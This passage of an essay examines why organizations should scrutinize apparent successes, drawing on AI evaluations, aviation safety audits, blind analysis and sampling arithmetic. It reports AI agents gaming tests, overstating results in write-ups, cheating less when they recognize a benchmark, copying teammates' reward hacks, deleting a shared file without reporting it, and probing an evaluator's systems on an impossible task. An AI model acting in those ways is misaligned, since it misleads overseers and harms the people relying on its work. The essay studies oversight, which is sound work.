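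Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to set against the favorable numbers. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

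OpenAI did scrutinize this apparent success. People talked with the model and noticed something was wrong, but the company mistakenly gave their unease less weight than the scores.

The case is weaker support for Christiano's larger argument, because he is worried about divergence that people can't see or can't agree on. Here, users noticed the problem within days and complained publicly, and OpenAI reversed the update almost at once. A slightly less sycophantic update might have passed the same tests without causing an outcry, but nobody can tell from this case how often that happens.

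### Test scores and usable work

Programming offers a clearer comparison, because a project can run automated tests on code and also ask an experienced person whether to accept it. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an agent that had attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time. When METR's staff reviewed the passing code by hand, they judged that none of it was ready for the projects to adopt. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

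METR followed this with a larger study in 2026, in which open-source maintainers reviewed solutions to a popular set of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests, after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written code that their projects had accepted. Unlike human programmers, the AI agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so some of the rejected solutions might have needed only one more round of changes.

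In that study, the gap also widened across the models METR compared, because maintainers' approval rose more slowly than test scores. This is a mild form of proxy divergence, since the code improved by both standards, and a handful of models is weak evidence for a trend.

Agents' own reports of their work can be another misleading proxy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the agents had never seen. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best effort achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, yet their write-ups overstated the results.

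Epoch AI could correct those write-ups because it already knew what the human technique achieved. A company that asks an agent for a new discovery has no known result for comparison, so its managers may see little more than a confident report of success. Checking that report would mean rerunning the experiments, which would take a similar amount of computing time.

Epoch AI also gave agents its employees' ordinary work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average under the standards Epoch AI applies to people. They suggest that models do better on benchmarks partly because many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself.

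The next generation of models had not closed the gap a month later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index. This shows that a gap exists, but not that it has widened. An earlier attempt to automate one Epoch AI researcher's job had failed on every task, so performance on real work may well be rising too.

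### Whether stronger models cheat more

Evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts the idea that AI systems naturally exploit their measures more as they become more capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations, defining it as a shortcut outside a task's scope or against its rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concluded that training methods strongly affect how often models cheat.

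In one case, AISI staff accidentally gave a model a task that was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Since only cheating could produce a pass, an impossible task is an extreme version of a gap between measure and goal.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison in December 2026 that points further in the same direction. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test.

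| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models available cheated the least. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Anyone who checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

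The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the top few models means little. But uncertainty of that size could not explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

OpenAI reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the improvement to changes ranging from the data in early training to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

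Better grading could reconcile these results with the curves that Gao and colleagues found. Optimizing harder against a fixed proxy widens the gap, but a developer who also improves the proxy can train a stronger model that exploits it less. Capability alone therefore seems a poor predictor of divergence, and optimization pressure is a better one if the proxy stays the same. Comparisons between released models can't separate the effects of capability and optimization pressure, because developers usually change the model, the amount of training and the proxy together.

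A cheating test is also a proxy, however, and a model might behave well mainly when it recognizes the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed models in an artificial situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior lowered the rate to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

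The author spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 had very rarely cheated in most of the author's other tests, so the evaluator nearly dismissed the few flagged runs as errors by the automated grader. Closer inspection showed that the flags were correct. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

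Cheating can also spread between agents without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before their team's shared record contained any work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

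The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In teams like these, other agents can copy a gamed success that nobody examines. Divergence could then grow even without more capable models or new training.

Hidden divergence can grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant. AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. Suppose agents cheat in 5 percent of runs and reviewers catch four-fifths of the cases, leaving undetected cheating in 1 percent of runs. If the methods become subtler and reviewers catch only two-fifths, undetected cheating triples to 3 percent. The recorded rate would fall from 4 percent to 2 percent, so agents would appear to be cheating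 less.

### Whether checking weakens where the gap is widest

Specialist evaluators have sometimes checked a high score more closely because they suspected a gap behind it. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 88.8 on a benchmark of command-line work. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that the model sometimes cheated, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

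METR (2026) evaluated the same model on software tasks and warned that the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain behavior. AISI says that cheating significantly affected that evaluation. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, so its scrutiny was not fully independent. AISI manually reviews the records behind all the capability results it publishes.

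This extra care is a response to visible failures, though. Evaluators look for cheating because others had already caught models searching for answers online and tampering with scoring systems, and the evaluators' methods suit the kinds of cheating they know about. AISI found that asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, since models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

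Some high scores have also not received this treatment. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates near 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and called the benchmark saturated without auditing the passes for cheating. Once nearly every model passes a test, it no longer separates good models from better ones, so evaluators have little reason to study the results, though it may still be worth checking how the models passed.

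AI results are also becoming harder to scrutinize well. A November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." AISI warns that rapid releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify results. Checks could therefore weaken when systems are improving fastest, even among people who know that checking matters.

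Ordinary users rarely have an evaluator's time or access to records. The experiments with recruiters and programmers did not vary the gap between the apparent and real quality of AI work, so they can't show whether users check less carefully when the work is worse than it looks.

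## Ways of examining success, and what they cost

For decades, some airlines have examined uneventful flights, much as an AI evaluator might read the records behind a high score. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether organizations can examine successes the way they examine failures, and whether doing so is worthwhile.

### Recording ordinary flights

Investigators use an airliner's flight data recorder after a crash, but some airlines also analyze data from flights where nothing went wrong. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a Government Accountability Office report, describes the process. A second recorder can store hundreds of measurements, such as altitude, speed and throttle settings. Software flags any reading beyond the airline's limits for 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as descending too fast on approach. A team then checks whether the reading is genuine and looks for the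 cause.

One airline found this way that its aircraft were descending too fast toward a particular runway much more often than elsewhere. The air traffic control approach was too high and forced pilots into a steep final descent. The approach changed after the airline shared its data with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An accident investigator would have had no reason to look at those flights.

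An FAA contractor estimated that a program for 50 aircraft would cost $759,000 a year, or about $5 per flight hour, and save $1.65 million. Only $165,000 of the savings came from having fewer accidents. The rest came from using less fuel and avoiding unnecessary engine maintenance. To get the $165,000, the contractor assumed that accident costs would fall by 1 percent. They would have to fall by about 4.6 percent for safety alone to cover the program's cost. GAO could not verify these estimates, but if they are roughly right, the financial case depended on the fuel and maintenance savings, and reviews of success in other fields may not produce similar savings.

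Small airlines pay more per flight because they need analysts too. For an airline with 15 aircraft, the estimated cost was nearly $11 per flight hour. In 2010 GAO reported that the price of equipment and fear of sanctions had kept some carriers, especially smaller ones, out of voluntary safety programs. To reassure pilots, airlines generally agree not to use the data for discipline, and they remove the crew's identity from it, usually within a week. Four U.S. airlines had such programs in 1997. According to FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, 57 operators had one in 2026.

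These programs record every flight, but people mostly look at the ones that crossed a limit. They are still checking failures first, although they now count crossing a limit as a failure. If a crew skipped a checklist and then landed perfectly, the software would flag nothing. Some newer software can also display the full range of readings, which could reveal a slow shift toward a limit before any flight crosses it.

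### Observers in the cockpit

An airline can put a trained observer, usually another pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat to see what crews do on flights that stay within limits. The International Civil Aviation Organization's manual *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) sets out the rules. The crew may refuse. The observer records no names, flight numbers or dates, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. The observer writes down the difficulties the crew met, the mistakes they made, how they dealt with both, and what they did well.

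ICAO argues that incident reports can't replace observation, because people don't report shortcuts they now consider normal. Observers can also help show whether the people or the rule is at fault. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) gives the example of a callout that crews miss during landing. If 5 percent of crews miss it, the problem may be with those crews, but if half do, the problem is probably with the procedure.

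At one airline that pioneered the method, observers recorded errors on 74 percent of flights between 1996 and 1998, and 85 percent of those errors had no consequences. Yet in 1996 crews caught and corrected only 15 percent of their errors, so many mistakes apparently did no harm even though the crew didn't notice them.

The airline then revised its checklists, procedures and training. By 1998 crews were catching 55 percent of their errors, and the share of approaches that failed the airline's stability criteria had fallen from 34.2 to 13.1 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, and flight recorder data showed a similar decline. But there was no comparison airline, and ICAO was promoting the method. The two years are also harder to compare because the airline had replaced its "perfect approach" standard with defined tolerances, although according to the manual the 1998 criteria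 were stricter.

Smaller improvements are hard to detect with audits of this size. FAA gives an example in which unstable approaches fall from 16 percent of flights in one audit to 12 percent in the next, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. If each audit covered 300 flights, chance alone could easily produce that difference. Each audit would need about 580 flights for a four-point drop to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

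The observations also link drifting from the rules to making mistakes. Flight Safety Foundation reported that crews who deliberately broke no rules made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 3.9 for crews who broke one rule and 7.5 for those who broke two or more. All three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties. Breaking rules may lead to mistakes, or careless crews may do more of both.

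Observing 100 domestic flights takes about 50 working days, and preparing the data usually takes longer than collecting it. The whole process takes six to 12 months, and the FAA recommends repeating it every three years. Airlines have found this manageable enough to use widely. By 2018, one company had helped more than 80 operators make about 25,000 observations (AIN, 2018).

Pilots may fly unusually carefully when someone is watching, which the FAA calls "angel" performance. Its guidance says workers soon return to normal when their peers observe them. An airline should also wait at least a year after a major accident before observing pilots, because everyone will be on their best behavior. So the period when managers are keenest to investigate is a poor time to find out how people usually work.

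### Reviewing exercises and missions that went well

Most organizations could hold a meeting after a success more easily than they could install recorders or bring in observers. In 2005 the psychologists Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi reported an experiment with Israeli soldiers practicing navigation. After each day of training, some soldiers reviewed only their failures, and others reviewed their successes as well. Those who reviewed both improved more on later exercises.

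The soldiers could at first explain their failures more fully than their successes, and reviewing successes helped fill that gap. This is unusually direct evidence that examining success can improve performance, but the study was a field quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gain. Navigation exercises also give quick, clear results, unlike a five-year project.

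Ellis and colleagues reported in 2006 that people learned most after a success from reviewing what they had done wrong, while any kind of review helped after a failure. A meeting that only celebrates a good result may therefore teach people little.

MacCormack (2004), in *Management Lessons from Mars*, similarly recommends a post-mortem on every project to find out why it succeeded and what could have made it fail. NASA began trying to build spacecraft faster and more cheaply in the early 1990s, and lost two Mars missions within three months in 1999. It investigated the loss of the Polar Lander but never did a detailed post-mortem on Pathfinder, which landed successfully in 1997. MacCormack points out that the Pathfinder team could have made just as many mistakes.

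This argument is based on conversations with NASA managers, and nobody knows what a Pathfinder post-mortem would have found. It might also have come too late, because small spacecraft typically took more than four years from initial design to completed mission, so the Polar Lander was already in development when Pathfinder landed. NASA also had trouble using the lessons it did record. In a 2001 survey, only a quarter of its managers had contributed to its database of lessons, and about as many didn't know it existed. Practice probably varied within the agency, since Hill says in *Building a Culture of Continuous Improvement at NASA* that Mission Control also examines its successes in detail.

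It may take less effort to get people to notice which successes nearly failed. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley, Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers studied this in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, using reports of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions. According to Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA’s Tragedies* (2014), the reports covered 1989 to 2010. People reported more near misses when NASA's leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. Each emphasis had its own effect, and the two also interacted.

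The increase in reports might mean only that people felt freer to mention near misses, not that they recognized more of them. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments, in which both messages also made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from an ordinary success. The messages cost almost nothing, but Madsen warned that employees can tell what managers really value, so leaders have to back the messages up, which could mean delaying a launch.

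### Settling the method before seeing the result

Reviewers who know a project succeeded may judge its decisions too kindly. Some physicists avoid a similar problem by hiding their results from themselves, a method called blind analysis. Researchers tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop when it looks right, so the mistakes that survive push results toward what everyone expected. In a 2015 article in Nature, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis.

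Suppose physicists expect a measurement of 70, and their data would give 73. A computer program adds a secret number, say 11.6, so they see 84.6 and can't tell whether the true result agrees with expectations. They correct their software and decide which data to exclude. Then they remove the secret number and publish the result, whatever it is.

Particle physicists and cosmologists have used blind analysis in major experiments, so it is practical, at least for work that consists mostly of data. It takes some extra planning, and researchers can't use a strange result to spot an error until late in the analysis. If they find an error after seeing the real result, they can still correct it, but they should say that they had already seen the result when they made the correction.

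A hospital or bank could remove the outcome from a file before a reviewer judges the decision. That would directly address outcome bias, but someone would have to prepare the file, and it wouldn't work for a result everyone has heard about. AI evaluators could similarly decide what counts as cheating before they see a model's score.

### How many successes to check

An organization that can't review every success can check a random sample. If a share p of successes is flawed and a reviewer spots a share d of the flaws, the chance of finding no flaws in n checks is (1 − pd)ⁿ. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flaw. The last column sets d at 39 percent, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the coding experiment.

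| Successes that are flawed | Checks if reviewers spot every flaw | Checks if they spot 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 76 |
| 1% | 299 | 767 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,680 |

If each check takes two hours, 29 checks take about a week and a half of one person's time. The 7,680 checks in the bottom row would take more than seven years. Discovering a common flaw through random audits therefore takes little staff time, but looking for a rare one takes a great deal.

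Finding one flaw also leaves most of the others in place. If 100 of 1,000 successes are flawed, a reviewer who checks 29 at random and misses nothing would find about three. The audit is more useful if those three point to a common cause, such as a bad template, that the organization can fix everywhere at once.

Whether checking successes is worth the money depends on how common flaws are and how much harm they do. Suppose a check costs $200 and reviewers spot 39 percent of flaws. Finding one flaw then costs about $5,100 if 10 percent of successes are flawed, and about $513,000 if 0.1 percent are. The higher cost could be reasonable for an aircraft part but absurd for an expense claim. Reviewers can lower the cost per flaw by concentrating on suspicious successes, such as profits that are too high for the risk, but they also need some random checks to find problems that nobody suspected.

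### Checking work that AI has done

AI developers face this problem with their own research, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes checking whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-written work understand it well enough to explain it, even if it has passed every test.

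Independent auditors would choose an important experiment or change, sometimes at random, and study it before telling the people responsible. They would then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The staff would have to explain, without help from AI, how the work was designed, what it does and how it fails. Between them, they would need to understand the design, the code and the process deeply, and know the results well. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can.

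If they failed, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release and have to withdraw affected releases. The company would not discipline individuals, for much the same reason that airlines don't punish the pilots they observe.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff would fail a quarter of such audits, 17 random ones would give a 99 percent chance of at least one failure. If staff would fail only 5 percent, the same chance would require 90 audits. The audits might also improve work that no auditor examines. In earlier experiments, people who felt accountable for their decisions put more effort into verifying information from a machine.

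No company has tried these audits, so there is no evidence yet that they find flaws. An engineer could understand a piece of code thoroughly and still share the mistaken assumption behind it. Passing an audit would show that someone could notice a problem, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the work is sound.

A related proposal deals with cases that software handles without showing them to anyone. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a system for submarine crews that would sort security alerts and pass on fewer of the less important ones when the crew was busy. It would record every alert it handled by itself and periodically require a person to review a sample.

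Without the sample, such a system may look successful simply because its mistakes are hidden. Suppose it handles 4,000 alerts a day and a person reviews 1 percent of them. After eight days the reviewer would have seen 320 alerts, enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake if the system gets 1 percent wrong.

Conklin and colleagues also hope the reviews will prevent complacency. Operators in the cockpit experiments stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, but sampling a machine's decisions doesn't make the machine less predictable. The review design is untested, and a reviewer who sees 300 correct decisions in a row might even become complacent.

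### More testing for more capable models

AI companies' safety frameworks, their policies for testing and restricting powerful models, go against the habit of checking good results less, because a high score leads to more scrutiny. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required the company to test again after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, published the same year, called for tests at every doubling. If a model shows a dangerous ability in these tests, such as skill at hacking, the company must strengthen its safeguards.

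That scrutiny mainly concerns whether the model is dangerous, so a company can follow its framework without finding out whether a model got its scores legitimately. Bodkin and colleagues also say they know of no framework that requires staff to show they understand what they are building before development continues. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of automation in its research would trigger limits.

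OpenAI recently had to decide whether to hold back a stronger model. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

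This is good evidence that a developer won't always let a new model through. OpenAI had relevant tests, which it lacked for the sycophantic update of April 2025, and it accepted a delay because of the results.

However, GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that OpenAI had chosen in advance, so OpenAI was responding to a failure when it shelved the model, though it found that failure before the public could. The case is weak evidence of what happens when a model passes every test. To learn that, an outsider would need to know how closely the company examines passing results, and whether it examines surprisingly good ones more closely.

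Tests before release also come too late for some risks, because companies use new models internally before the public can. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed.

### Delays, tired reviewers and flaws nobody recognizes

The most obvious objection to examining successes is that it slows everyone down. Seventeen comprehension audits a quarter would mean only about 26 hours of meetings, but the auditors would need much longer to prepare, and one failed audit could hold up a release. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to make the audits easier. Bodkin and colleagues think that outside auditors and legal requirements would help, but so far these auditors mostly depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

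Fatigue is harder to fix with rules. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them and considered 83 percent false alarms. Adding a sample of apparent successes to that workload would probably make people check everything less carefully. Reviewers need separate time to examine successes, and managers who won't mark them down for finding nothing, the way supervisors marked down auditors.

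Reviews can become routine even when records show the same share of work being reviewed. In a study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues looked at code with no detected AI use, excluding accounts that submitted huge numbers of changes. People reviewed about 80 percent of those changes in early 2024, and about the same share in late 2025 and the first half of 2026. But by June 2026, their comments per line of code had fallen to 46 percent of the early-2024 level. For code written with AI, comments per line had fallen to 36 percent of that level.

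Comments per line may have fallen without reviewers becoming lazy, because regular contributors were typically submitting nearly three times as much code. Even if reviewers had written as many comments as before, the number per line would have dropped to about 35 percent of its earlier level. Still, a manager who tracked only the share of changes that got a review would have missed most of the decline.

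Extra checks help least when reviewers can't recognize the flaw. The figure of 76 checks is the same whether reviewers have a 39 percent chance of spotting each flaw or can easily spot 39 percent of flaws and can't see the rest. In the second case, no number of extra checks would catch the other 61 percent. Real work probably falls in between, as it did in the coding experiment, where some defects were much harder to spot than others.

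An organization can measure part of this problem by planting flaws and counting how many its reviewers find. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI research, in which a company would direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether its usual oversight detected the sabotage. Such a test costs little compared with thousands of audits, and it can show that a review process is nearly worthless before anyone relies on it. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so reviewers could score well on the test and still miss other kinds.
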